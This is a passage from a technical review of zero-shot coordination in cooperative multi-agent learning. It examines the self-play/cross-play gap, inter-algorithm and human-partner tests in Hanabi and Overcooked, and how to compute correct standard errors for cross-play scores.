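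However, the size of the gap does not always identify the saboteurs. In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) measured sabotage in a game where two agents must meet at one of four points. They added a boundary that ends the game if an agent crosses it, and counted how often agents crossed it in cross-play. They trained eight agents with each of three methods. LIPO only minimises cross-play scores, CoMeDi is the mixed-play method from Sarkar and colleagues, and XPM-Sim, their own method, has agents practise self-play from simulated copies of states that came up in cross-play.

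| Method | Games ending in sabotage | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIPO | 59% | 2.12 | −130.65 | 132.77 |
| CoMeDi | 9% | 30.67 | −114.01 | 144.68 |
| XPM-Sim | 1.1% | 21.50 | −114.50 | 136.00 |

CoMeDi and XPM-Sim had almost the same cross-play score, although sabotage was about eight times as common with CoMeDi. LIPO had the most sabotage but the smallest gap, because its agents also did worse with their own partners. A researcher could not tell from the gap or the cross-play average which agents had learned different conventions. Crossing the boundary is also an imperfect measure of sabotage, since a clumsy agent could cross it by accident.

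Loo and colleagues nevertheless use the gap as evidence of diversity in Overcooked, where they have no comparable measure of sabotage. Agents from the full version of their method, which learns its own simulator, delivered an average of 12.36 dishes in self-play and 0.42 in cross-play. That gap could reflect different conventions, sabotage or both. Pure sabotage is less likely because an agent that had practised with one set of these partners delivered 6.62 dishes with a new set, so at least some of the new partners cooperated with an unfamiliar agent.

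### Averages that hide clusters

An average gap can also hide which pairings fail, as in the earlier matrix of four runs. When runs form clusters like these, agents already play perfectly with part of the population and might only need a way to tell which convention a partner follows.

If a large population is divided equally among m conventions, and partners with different conventions score D, then

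gap = (1 − 1/m) × (SP − D)

A gap of 8 could come from two conventions that lose 16 points when they clash, or from five that lose 10. In the matrices that Treutlein and colleagues published for the two-lever game, Other-Play runs fall into groups whose members work well together but fail with members of other groups. The average cross-play score is close to 0, but hardly any pairings score near that average.

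Agents can also cluster by their training settings. The three Other-Play agents with the simplest networks cooperated almost perfectly with each other in Hanabi, but their pairings fill only six of the 132 off-diagonal cells in the matrix, so they barely affect its average of 15.32. In a similar matrix of 40 Hanabi agents, Forkel and colleagues found that agents with different entropy coefficients were almost fully compatible if both coefficients were high and close together. The average of such a matrix therefore depends on which settings the researcher included.

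### Splitting the gap in two

The gap compares an agent's score with strangers to its score with its own partner. It leaves out how well strangers could have done. Let C be the highest average cross-play score that any method could achieve without prior agreement about the particular game. The gap then splits into two parts:

SP − XP = (SP − C) + (C − XP)

If the agents play well, SP − C is the number of points they gain from having trained together, which no method can give to strangers. Better training could recover only C − XP, the points that strangers could have scored but didn't.

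In the three-action game, self-play agents score 2 with their own partners and an average of 0 with others. Without agreement, players have no reason to prefer action 1 or action 2, so we can find C by assuming that each player chooses each of these actions with probability q. Their average score is then 1 − 4q², which is highest when q = 0 and both always choose action 3. So C is 1, and the gap of 2 divides into 1 point available only to partners who had trained together and 1 point that was also available to strangers. More generally, Treutlein and colleagues proved that for players who share no labels, C equals the highest possible score under the Other-Play objective.

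The table applies the same calculation to other small games, assuming large populations split equally among the equivalent conventions.

| Game and training | SP | XP | C | Gap | SP − C | C − XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten identical levers, self-play | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nine levers worth 1 and one worth 0.9, self-play | 1 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Cat/dog, revealing costs 3, self-play | 10 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
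| Cat/dog, revealing costs 8, self-play | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Cat/dog, revealing costs 8, high entropy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Two levers, two rounds, Other-Play | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two lever games in the first rows have nearly the same gap, but agents in the first game already do as well with strangers as anyone could, while agents in the second miss most of the available points. The two cat/dog games with self-play agents both have a gap of 10, but better training could recover 7 points in one and only 2 in the other. With high entropy, the gap is zero because its two parts cancel out. The agents score 1 point less than the best strangers could achieve, with every partner.

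C depends on what counts as prior agreement. If the players in the first game had common labels and a rule to choose the first lever, C would be 1 and the whole gap would be avoidable. A tie-breaking rule shared across runs can also inflate cross-play scores, because it is a prior agreement of the kind C is supposed to exclude. In some games it could even lift XP above C.

In larger games, nobody knows C exactly, but the best cross-play score so far gives a rough lower limit. For two-player Hanabi, that score is about 24.45. PPO agents with a low entropy coefficient scored 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play, so at least 9.00 of their 9.06-point gap was avoidable. This assumes that shared code does not explain why the runs that scored 24.45 were compatible, but inter-seed cross-play cannot rule that out.

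Even without a value for C, researchers can learn a good deal by reading SP and XP together. The level 1 Hanabi agents scored 1.06 with strangers, and the ordinary self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained with SAD scored 2.52, so neither group would be much use as partners. Their self-play scores, 1.04 and 23.97, show that the level 1 agents have barely learned the game, while the SAD agents play it very well but only with the partners they trained with.

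## Whether the gap predicts play with other programs and with people

Inter-seed cross-play pairs agents that share a method, a program and all its settings. In use, an agent is likely to meet partners less similar to it, such as agents trained with someone else's version of the same method or with a different method, or people. A small gap is much more useful if it also predicts how well the agent will play with such partners.

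### Other implementations of the same method

Zero-shot coordination assumes that separate teams each write their own program for an agreed method. Wolski and colleagues imitate this with cross-implementation cross-play, in which one research group writes many versions of a method and pairs agents from different versions. For two implementations k and m with S runs each, the score is

XP(k, m) = average of XP(run i of k, run j of m) over all S² pairs of runs

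They average this score over all pairs of different implementations, then compare it with the average inter-seed score within each implementation. If agents score lower across implementations, inter-seed cross-play overstates how well agents from independent teams would cooperate.

Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play in Yokai, with IPPO as the underlying learning algorithm. They started from three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients, then varied eight more details, including λ, the discount factor, the number of layers, the method for setting initial weights, and whether the learning rate falls during training. This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. Each run took up to nine hours on one graphics processor. They discarded the 11 implementations that averaged less than 5 in self-play. The remaining 11 all used networks with memory.

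Policies from these 11 averaged 4.89 with other seeds of the same implementation (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 with policies from other implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Wolski and colleagues conclude that the usual inter-seed test is a reasonable stand-in for the more expensive one. The difference is only 0.04 points. If the two averages were independent, its 95% interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.33, so a loss of more than about 7% would be unlikely. (They share policies, so this is only a rough calculation.)

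That supports a practice nearly everyone follows, but the result covers only one game, one learning algorithm and one method, as Wolski and colleagues acknowledge. Other methods may be more sensitive. Changing λ alone greatly altered PPO's inter-seed score in Hanabi, and agents trained at the two extremes of λ seem unlikely to play well together.

The 22 versions also differ in the learning algorithm but not in Other-Play itself, so this experiment does not cover disagreements that independent teams might have about which relabellings count as symmetries or which tie-breaking rules to use.

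Discarding the weak implementations is easier to defend, because a real team can measure its agent's self-play score before pairing it with another team's agent, and would presumably not release one that plays badly. Still, half of the implementations failed this check, and the result applies only to teams that have already got the method to work.

### Other methods

Lucas and Allen (2022) argue in *Any-Play* that cross-play within one method is too narrow a test, because an agent's future partners may not share its method. They cite an earlier experiment in which people strongly disliked playing Hanabi with an agent that had a top inter-seed cross-play score, and preferred one whose designers had not aimed for such a score. They also point to the 2018 and 2019 Hanabi competitions, where the winning score was 20.6 for programs playing with copies of themselves and 13.2 for programs playing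 with other entrants.

Their alternative is inter-algorithm cross-play:

inter-algorithm score of method α = average of J(π, π′), where π comes from α and π′ from any other method in the pool

Lucas and Allen also propose a training method, Any-Play, to raise this score. One agent, the specialiser, receives a random number at the start of each game. Its partner, the accommodator, tries to work out the number from the specialiser's play, and both earn extra reward when it succeeds. The specialiser therefore learns a recognisable style for each number, and the accommodator learns to play with all of them. Only the accommodator takes part in the tests. The method can depend heavily on how many numbers there are. In the cat/dog game, ten Any-Play agents all cooperated with one another when there were four numbers, the same as the number of actions available to the first player. With two, three,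 five or six numbers, some pairings failed.

For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen collected 128 agents from nine methods and had every pairing play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in all. IQL and VDN in the table are older self-play methods. The gap is calculated from the first two columns.

| Method | Self-play | Same-method XP | Gap | Inter-algorithm XP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
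| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 19.4 | 7.3 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 10.3 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 14.2 |

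Off-belief learning has no gap between its self-play and cross-play scores, but it scores worst when paired with agents trained by other methods. Lucas and Allen suggest that its runs all converge on one policy, which other training methods need not produce. An Any-Play method scores best in these pairings, although its self-play score is among the lowest.

Across the nine methods, the correlation between same-method and inter-algorithm cross-play scores is only 0.24. The gap predicts the inter-algorithm score hardly any better, with a correlation of −0.27. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two cross-play scores comes from off-belief learning. Among the other eight methods, their correlation is 0.95.

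The 0.95 may be too high, because many of the agents were trained with related methods. Of the 104 that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 build on VDN and 74 of those also use SAD. The pool may also favour methods designed for unfamiliar partners, since it contains many of them. Lucas and Allen therefore paired the agents from the other six methods only with agents from IQL, VDN and SAD. The best of the six, Any-Play with the auxiliary task, averaged only 7.4, and off-belief learning averaged 1.0. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task had raised the same-method score from 17.7 to 22.1, but with these partners it lowered the score from 5.9 to 5.6.

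Inter-algorithm scores from different pools are not comparable, as Lucas and Allen warn. Level-4 off-belief agents scored 5.2 with one pool and 13.5 in a later experiment with another. The second pool included off-belief agents of several levels, which probably helped.

Wolski and colleagues reply that zero-shot coordination assumes an agreed method, so inter-algorithm cross-play tests something else. By that standard, off-belief learning works almost perfectly, and its score of 5.2 is low because the partners follow different rules, not because the method failed. The reply is right about the formal problem, but it doesn't help anyone whose agent will meet partners that haven't agreed on a method, such as people.

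Kang and colleagues ran a similar test in Overcooked, pairing agents from six methods. Agents from most of the earlier methods did much worse with partners from other methods than with partners trained by the same method from different seeds, while agents trained with blocked states kept a high score.

### Choosing the test partners deliberately

A pool of whatever agents happen to be available will contain too many of some kinds and none of others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, instead generate test partners and select a varied set of them:

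1. They create each candidate partner by adding random bonuses and penalties for particular events to the game's ordinary reward. A cook might earn extra for putting dishes on the counter, for example. Because the ordinary reward stays in place, the candidate still has a reason to make soup.
2. They train each candidate together with a second agent that receives only the ordinary reward. This second agent becomes an approximate best response, the policy that scores highest with that candidate.
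3. They record how often each event occurs when a best response plays, which gives a list of numbers θ for each candidate. They then look for the set of candidates with the largest determinant of the matrix K, where K(i, j) = θᵢ · θⱼ. The determinant is large when the best responses differ from one another.
4. They add earlier, weaker versions of the selected partners, with which a best response scores about half as much.

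Step 3 compares the best responses to partners, not the partners' behavior, because two partners can behave differently and still have the same best response. A set of such partners would test only one skill, even if their behavior varied.

An agent's result with each partner is its score divided by the best response's score with that partner. This corrects for weak partners, with whom no agent could score well. The comparison of XP with C in the previous section is similar, but C is what strangers could achieve without any agreement, while the best response's score is what an agent could achieve by knowing the partner.

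Wang and colleagues tested whether scores with these partners predict scores with people. They ranked five training methods in two Overcooked kitchens by their scores with people and by their scores with several kinds of test partner. The table gives the rank correlation between the test-partner and human results, where 1 means the same order.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
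|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the methods that ranked first and fourth with people swapped places when tested with self-play partners. But agents trained by ordinary self-play ranked last of the five methods in both kitchens, whether tested with people or with any of the three kinds of test partner. Even poor test partners may therefore be enough to identify a very bad method, though ranking the better ones takes more care.

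With five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking is enough to lower the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. The first two rows are the same in Coordination Ring, and the larger differences in Counter Circuit come from a single kitchen. One of the five methods, HSP, trains agents with partners that have hidden preferences, much like the ZSC-Eval partners, which could give it an advantage in this test. But HSP also came first with people in Counter Circuit, so its ranking with the test partners was correct there.

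### Hanabi with people

Hu and colleagues tested two of their bots with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with each bot, in random order, and knew nothing about how either bot worked. Because some decks are much harder than others, two people played each deck, one with each bot.

Hu and colleagues used cross-play results to choose two bots to play with people, one trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task and one from an earlier set of self-play agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot (standard error 1.23) and 9.15 with the self-play bot (1.18), keeping their points even if they lost all three lives. They lost all three in 45% of games with the Other-Play bot and 85% with the self-play bot. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 decks, worse on three and equally well on two, a result with a probability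 of about 0.004 if neither bot were better.

The self-play bot scored 23.99 in self-play and 20.99 with other seeds, so it would have looked like a decent partner in an inter-seed test. With people it scored another 11.84 points lower. The Other-Play bot came from a group of mixed network designs that averaged 22.07 in cross-play, and with people it scored about six points below that average. Cross-play ranked the two bots correctly but gave very little indication of how badly the self-play bot would do with people.

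Two bots are too few to show that cross-play predicts human scores in general. They also came from separate training efforts, so Other-Play may not explain the whole difference between them.

### Bots that imitate people

Experiments with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built Hanabi bots to stand in for people. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, an online platform whose players use a set of strategies called the H-group conventions.

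Dizdarević and colleagues first trained networks to predict the human players' moves. These imitators were fragile. When the two-player versions played with themselves, 11% to 18% of games ended with a score of zero. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the original imitation. The two resulting two-player bots scored 22.55 and 22.97 in self-play and hardly ever scored zero. They still predicted the human move 63% of the time in games they had not trained on, only 3 and 8 percentage points below the pure imitators. They gave hints roughly as often as the human players did.

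Researchers cannot download these bots. They register an experiment in advance and get 1,000 games through a server, which makes it hard to train an agent specifically for the test. In these games, a team that loses all its lives scores zero. The first two-player results were:

| Method | Average score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 19.41 | 20 |
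| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| IPPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| The human-like bots themselves | 22.76 | 23 |

The best agent in this table had learned nothing from human games. It was trained with off-belief learning, the method that did worst with other programs in Lucas and Allen's experiment, though they used level 5. A designer who rejected that method for its inter-algorithm score would have rejected the best partner in the table. Other-Play's median of 19 is well above its average because many of its games went well and many others ended in zero.

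Several of these entries, including IPPO and fictitious co-play, are each based on a single training run. "Human" here means people who play on one website and know the H-group conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with people can fully validate the bots.

Chirra and colleagues provide a more direct test of the gap, because they measured it for several Hanabi methods and then paired the same agents with a bot from this challenge. (Their bot scores 23.80 in self-play, which suggests that it differs from the two above, so the scores in the two tables are not strictly comparable.)

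| Method | Self-play | Inter-seed XP | Gap | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 8.90 | 13.60 |
| PPO, high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 0.05 | 11.64 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 0.36 | 19.70 |
| Off-belief, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 0.03 | 14.92 |

High entropy removed nearly the whole gap but did not improve the score with the human-like bot. The score was two points lower, which could be chance, since the standard error for ordinary PPO is 1.54. The three methods with almost no gap scored from 11.64 to 19.70 with the bot, and the one with the largest gap of the three scored highest. The two off-belief rows come from different implementations with different learning algorithms, so the difference between them may not be due to the level.

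Another result from the same study suggests that the missing factor is knowledge of the partner's conventions, which helped more than compatibility with other runs. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Hanabi policies in the standard setting, they averaged 15.60 with one another and 6.02 with a second bot, Will-Hanabi. In a setting based on the H-group conventions, their average with one another fell to 10.49, but their score with Will-Hanabi rose to 12.79. Their score with the human-like bot also rose, from 11.08 to 13.51, though with large standard errors. Using the conventions takes some skill, however, since GPT-5.6 Luna's policies in the H-group setting scored less than 2 with every kind of partner.

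### Which partners people prefer

A good score doesn't guarantee that people like playing with an agent. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play Hanabi with two bots each, four games per bot, with the first game for practice. Participants then rated statements about, for example, whether they understood the bot's intentions and trusted it to do the right thing. The researchers added six of these ratings to get a teamwork score.

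They compared the teamwork score with measurements that need no human players. The correlations below exclude a bot that moved at random, because it was so much worse than the others that it would have dominated them.

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork score |
|---|---|
| Inter-seed cross-play | 0.23 |
| Self-play | 0.17 |
| Inter-algorithm cross-play | 0.05 |
| Score the bot achieved with people | 0.20 |

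Lucas and Allen had asked whether inter-algorithm cross-play would predict human preferences better than the narrower scores. Here it predicted them less well, and its correlation with them was not distinguishable from zero. The agents trained with Other-Play and Any-Play had the best inter-algorithm scores, 16.4 and 16.1, but people rated them low and gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings.

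Inter-seed cross-play predicted people's ratings of a bot slightly better than the score those people achieved with it did. This comparison needs care because the cross-play correlation covers only the five learned agents, while the other correlations also include two rule-based bots, which have no training runs to pair. All the correlations are between an agent's score and individual people's ratings. People rate the same bot differently, and no property of the bot could predict those differences, so the cross-play correlation of 0.23 probably understates how well cross-play predicts a bot's average rating.

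In the scores that Siu and colleagues published, the three off-belief agents had gaps of 0.10, 0.13 and 0.24, while the unpopular Other-Play and Any-Play agents had gaps of 0.89 and 1.13. The gap therefore separates the two groups, but the cross-play score does not, because the simplest off-belief agent scored lowest of the five in cross-play. But these are five agents from only three methods, and something else about off-belief learning may explain its popularity.

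One possibility is that off-belief agents rarely make moves that look foolish. Participants could press a button whenever they found a move questionable. Of the presses that followed a bot playing a card, 43% were for cards that were unplayable given the information the bot already had. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents made such moves more often than the other bots did. These moves are rare and may do little harm to a team's score when it has a life to spare, so a score averaged over whole games is unlikely to reveal them.

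### Overcooked with people

Kang and colleagues measured the gap and then tested the same methods with people. Forty participants each played 35 one-minute games, one for each combination of seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. Agents trained with blocked states scored highest in all five kitchens. They also had the fewest collisions with people per delivery and the best ratings for coordination.

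Inter-seed cross-play scores had ranked the same method first in every kitchen. The gap had not, since it would have ranked the blocked-states agents fifth of seven methods in Counter Circuit. The cross-play score is the better guide here, but this is one study, run by the designers of the winning method.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) describes a planned experiment that will rank training methods by how well their agents do with people and compare that ranking with the one from cross-play. A person and an agent will land a spacecraft together, with one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters, so neither can take over the whole task.

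### Whether high cross-play is necessary

After several methods failed in Hanabi, Hu and colleagues wrote that they now considered high cross-play scores "a necessary condition" for playing well with people at a first meeting.

A single agent can play well with people even if its training method has a low cross-play score. Suppose people always use convention A, and each training run settles on A or B with equal probability. Partners score 20 if their conventions match and 4 if they clash. Cross-play then averages 12, but half of the agents score 20 with people. The other half score 4, so the method's average with people is also 12. Low cross-play therefore still limits the score a designer can expect from a run chosen without testing it with people.

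The gap also need not predict how well a method that learns from human data will play with people. An agent trained to follow a person's lead may do very well with people and badly with a copy of itself, because each waits for the other to start. The H-group policies from Claude Sonnet 5 show a mild version of this pattern, since they scored higher with both bots than with one another.

For agents trained without human data, the evidence supports Hu and colleagues' claim fairly well as a rule of thumb. The agents that did best with people or human-like bots came from Other-Play, off-belief learning and training with blocked states, all methods with high cross-play scores for their game. Ordinary self-play agents came last with people in both ZSC-Eval kitchens. But few experiments have paired people with agents that have very low cross-play scores, so the rule has not been tested much. In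 the preference study, for example, all five learned agents scored above 21 with partners trained from other seeds.

A high cross-play score does not guarantee good play with people or human-like bots. The self-play bot that scored 20.99 with other seeds scored 9.15 with people, and the high-entropy agents fell from 24.43 in cross-play to 11.64 with a human-like bot. Cross-play between seeds cannot reveal a habit that all the runs share, even if no person shares it.

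## Random seeds and the uncertainty of the gap

Researchers usually estimate the gap from three to a dozen training runs per method, and repeating the experiment with new seeds would give a different gap, sometimes a very different one. The standard error estimates how much the result would vary if they repeated the whole experiment, including training. The usual way of calculating it makes cross-play scores look much more certain than they are.

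### More games or more runs

Chance affects a cross-play average in two ways. The games played by each pair of policies may be lucky or unlucky, and the training runs may happen to produce policies that work together unusually well or badly. Playing more games reduces only the first effect.

With S runs, chance variation between games adds s²/(G × S(S − 1)) to the variance of XP, where s is the standard deviation of single-game scores within a cell and G is the number of games per cell. With a standard deviation of 5 points, four runs and 5,000 games per cell, the resulting standard error is about 0.02 points. Forkel and colleagues treat this error as negligible because games are so quick to play.

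Confusing the two kinds of luck makes the estimate look far more precise than it is. In the earlier matrix of four runs, where pairs score 20 or 4 depending on whether their conventions match, 5,000 games per cell make 60,000 cross-play games. Treating these games as independent gives a standard error of about 0.03. The correct value, derived below, is 3.27, about a hundred times larger.

The run is therefore the sampling unit. Each run is one draw from the policies that the training method can produce, so S runs give S draws, however many cells they fill. Eight runs fill 56 off-diagonal cells, but each run supplies a player for 14 of them, so one bad run lowers 14 scores together.

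Social scientists have the same difficulty with data on pairs, such as disputes between countries. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) points out that many analyses ignore the likely correlation between pairs that share a member.

### The usual formula and disjoint pairs

Forkel and colleagues examine the standard calculation in an appendix. For a two-player game, it works as follows:

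- σ² is the sum of the off-diagonal cells' squared distances from XP, divided by S(S − 1) − 1.
- The standard error is σ/√(S(S − 1)).

XP is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeats of the experiment would be neither too high nor too low. Sharing runs between cells doesn't change this, because correlated numbers have the same expected average as independent ones. But the standard error is not valid, because dividing by √(S(S − 1)) is correct only if all the cells are independent.

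Forkel and colleagues propose using each run only once. Eight runs make four disjoint pairs, for example run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4, and so on. The two seatings of each pair are averaged into one score, which gives m = S/2 independent scores X₁, …, Xₘ. The ordinary formulas then apply:

- XP = (X₁ + … + Xₘ)/m
- standard error = √[sum of (Xₖ − XP)² / (m(m − 1))]

With n players, the runs form groups of n instead of pairs.

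Using disjoint groups takes many runs. Four runs make two pairs but only one group of three or four, and a standard error can't be calculated from one group. In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues needed more than 60, 80 and 100 hours on one graphics processor to train a single run for three, four and five players, respectively. Ten disjoint groups of five would therefore take more than 5,000 hours. They keep the usual formula in their table of Hanabi scores, partly because training takes so long and partly to match the earlier work they compare with. They used disjoint groups for their graphs of the entropy coefficient, which had 48 runs per setting in Overcooked and 16 in Yokai, but only four in Hanabi.

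Wolski and colleagues used disjoint pairs when comparing Yokai implementations, partly because three of the eight seeds in one implementation were noticeably weaker than the rest. They argue that under the usual scheme these three would take part in a disproportionate number of pairings.

This is a mistake as far as the average is concerned. Three weak runs appear in 18 of the 28 possible pairs, or 64%. In a random set of four disjoint pairs they appear in either two or three, which also averages 64%. Disjoint pairs correct the standard error but leave the expected influence of weak runs exactly as it was. (The pairings across implementations are not fully independent either. Each policy meets one partner from each of the ten other implementations, so the narrow interval for that score is probably too narrow.)

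### A formula for the whole matrix

Disjoint pairs leave most of the matrix unused, since eight runs form 28 pairs and the method keeps four. An alternative is to average all the pairs and compute the correct variance of that average. Such an average is called a U-statistic, and Ferguson derives the formula for its variance in the lecture notes *U-Statistics* (2005).

Let X(i, j) be the score of runs i and j, averaged over both seatings so that the order doesn't matter. The formula needs two quantities:

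- z2 is the variance of X(i, j) when both runs are random.
- z1 is the variance, from one run to another, of a run's expected score with a random partner.

There are P = S(S − 1)/2 pairs. The variance of their average is 1/P² times the sum of the covariances between every pair and every pair, itself included. Take the pair made up of runs 1 and 2:

1. With itself, it has a covariance of z2.
2. It shares exactly one run with 2(S − 2) other pairs. Once that run is fixed, the two scores depend on different partners and are independent, so they vary together only because some runs do better with everyone. Their covariance is z1.
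3. It has no run in common with the remaining pairs, so the covariance is zero.

Every pair contributes the same total, z2 + 2(S − 2)z1, and there are P of them. Hence

Var(XP) = 2/(S(S − 1)) × [2(S − 2)z1 + z2]

and the standard error is the square root. The variance for disjoint pairs is 2z2/S.

The two are equal if each run adds its own contribution to a pair's score. In that case z1 has its largest possible value, z2/2, and the additional pairs provide no new information. In all other cases the whole matrix is more precise. How much more depends on whether scores differ because some runs are better than others or because some runs work better together.

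### Two equally likely conventions

In the example with four runs, suppose training leads to convention A or B with equal probability. Two runs then match half the time, so the true XP is 12 and the true gap is 8. Every pair's score is 8 points above or below 12, which makes z2 = 64. A run with either convention averages 12 points with a random partner, so z1 = 0. The variance is 64/6 = 10.67 and the standard error is 3.27.

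With four runs, half of all experiments produce a three-to-one split and a gap of 8. Three in eight produce an even split, as in the original matrix, and a gap of 10.67. In the remaining one in eight, all four runs settle on the same convention and no gap appears. A researcher who saw four perfectly compatible agents could easily conclude that the training method had solved the problem.

Using only two disjoint pairs gives a standard error of 5.66 here, so leaving out the other four loses a lot of precision. The usual formula gives 2.27 for the even split and 2.41 for three to one. Both are too low because the formula counts the two seatings of each pair as separate evidence, even though they have the same score.

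### Some runs are weak

Sharing runs between pairs is a bigger problem when the runs differ in quality. Suppose each of eight runs is weak with probability 1/4, and a pair scores 20 if both its runs are sound and 4 otherwise.

Both runs are sound with probability 9/16, so the true XP is 13 and z2 = 16² × 9/16 × 7/16 = 63. With a random partner, a sound run averages 16 points and a weak run averages 4, so z1 = 0.75 × 3² + 0.25 × 9² = 27. The variance is (12 × 27 + 63)/28 = 13.8.

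| Method | Standard error of XP |
|---|---|
| Whole matrix, correct formula | 3.72 |
| Four disjoint pairs | 3.97 |
| Whole matrix, usual formula | about 1.06 |

The usual formula for the standard error treats the 56 cells as independent. It divides the variance of 63 by 56 and takes the square root, giving 1.06, which is too small by a factor of three and a half. In practice the formula gives slightly less than 1.06, because scores within one matrix tend to vary less than scores across experiments. Averaging only disjoint pairs is nearly as precise as averaging the whole matrix, since most of the uncertainty comes from how many runs happen to be weak.

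The same formula shows roughly how far off published standard errors may be. For PPO with a low entropy coefficient in two-player Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues report a cross-play score of 15.45 with a usual standard error of 1.89, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6.5 points among the 12 cells. If the seats don't matter, the true standard error is probably between 2.8 (if z1 is zero) and 6.3 (if z1 is as large as possible).

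This makes it less surprising that four other runs, apparently with the same settings, scored 22.78. The two results differ by almost four standard errors as printed, but perhaps by only one to three if the standard errors are calculated correctly.

### The gap needs its own standard error

The SP and XP averages come from the same runs, so combining their standard errors as if they were independent, by adding the squares and taking the square root, can misstate the uncertainty of the gap. A bad batch of runs may lower both averages together, in which case much of the error cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

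In the example with weak runs, if a weak run also scores 4 with itself, the true SP is 16, with a standard error of 2.45 for eight runs, and the true gap is 3. The correct standard error of the gap is 1.35, but treating SP and XP as independent would give 4.45, which is larger than the gap.

To calculate it, define a gap for each pair of runs:

D(i, j) = [SP(i) + SP(j)]/2 − X(i, j)

The average of D over all pairs equals the overall gap because every run appears in the same number of pairs. The gap is therefore also a U-statistic, and the formula above applies with z1 and z2 calculated from D instead of X. In this example, D is 8 if exactly one of the two runs is weak and 0 otherwise. That gives z1 = 3 and z2 = 15, so the variance is (12 × 3 + 15)/28 = 1.82 and the standard error is 1.35. Averaging D over disjoint pairs instead would give a standard error of 1.94.

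The independent calculation can also make the gap look too certain. This happens if the runs with the most specialised conventions do best with their own partners and worst with strangers, so that SP and XP move in opposite directions. A reader who has only the separate standard errors of SP and XP can't tell which case applies. When SP hardly varies, as in the example with two conventions, the gap and XP have almost the same standard error.

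### Estimating the error from one matrix

The examples so far were invented, so z1 and z2 were known. In a real experiment, researchers have to estimate the error from the matrix they have. There are at least three ways to do this.

The most direct way to estimate the variance of XP is to use an unbiased formula for the variance of a U-statistic. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) gives the formula for averages over pairs as U² − ζ₀. For cross-play, U is XP, and ζ₀ is the average of X(i, j) × X(k, l) over all choices of four different runs, so the formula requires at least four runs. Two scores with no run in common are independent, so ζ₀ estimates the square of the true XP, and subtracting it from U² leaves an estimate of the variance.

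Another method, the jackknife, leaves out one run at a time:

1. Delete run i's row and column, including its self-play cell, and recalculate the gap from the other runs. Call the result gᵢ.
2. Do the same for every run.
3. The standard error is √[(S − 1)/S × sum of (gᵢ − average g)²].

The jackknife tends to overestimate the variance. In *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife*, Lin, Lunde and Sarkar (2020) proved that, for networks, its variance estimate is on average never too small, provided the statistic stays the same when the nodes are renumbered. (Their version omits the factor (S − 1)/S and refers to a network with one node fewer.) Their result is for networks that record only whether a link exists, and it extends an older inequality of Efron and Stein for independent observations. If randomness in the games is negligible, the older inequality applies directly to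 the gap, because the gap then depends only on S independent runs and not on their order.

Le Minh (2026), in *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy*, explains the excess in tables with separate random influences on rows and columns. The jackknife counts the effect of a single row or column once, but it counts the effect of a particular row-column combination about twice, because deleting either the row or the column removes it. Something similar happens with two conventions, where the score depends entirely on the combination. For four runs, the jackknife variance is on average three times the true variance, and this ratio falls towards two as the number of runs increases.

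The third method, the bootstrap, draws S runs from the original S with replacement, rebuilds the matrix from them and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the recalculated gaps is the standard error. The bootstrap must resample whole runs, because resampling individual cells would treat them as independent.

Resampling runs often draws the same run twice, and the cell that pairs the two copies contains a self-play score, which must not count as cross-play. *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023) addresses the same problem in systems that compare identities. It replaces comparisons between two copies of the same identity with the overall average, but finds that this bootstrap overestimates the variance in small samples. In *Local bootstrap for network data*, Zu and Qin (2025) report that methods which resample a network's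 nodes directly often perform poorly in small or moderate samples.

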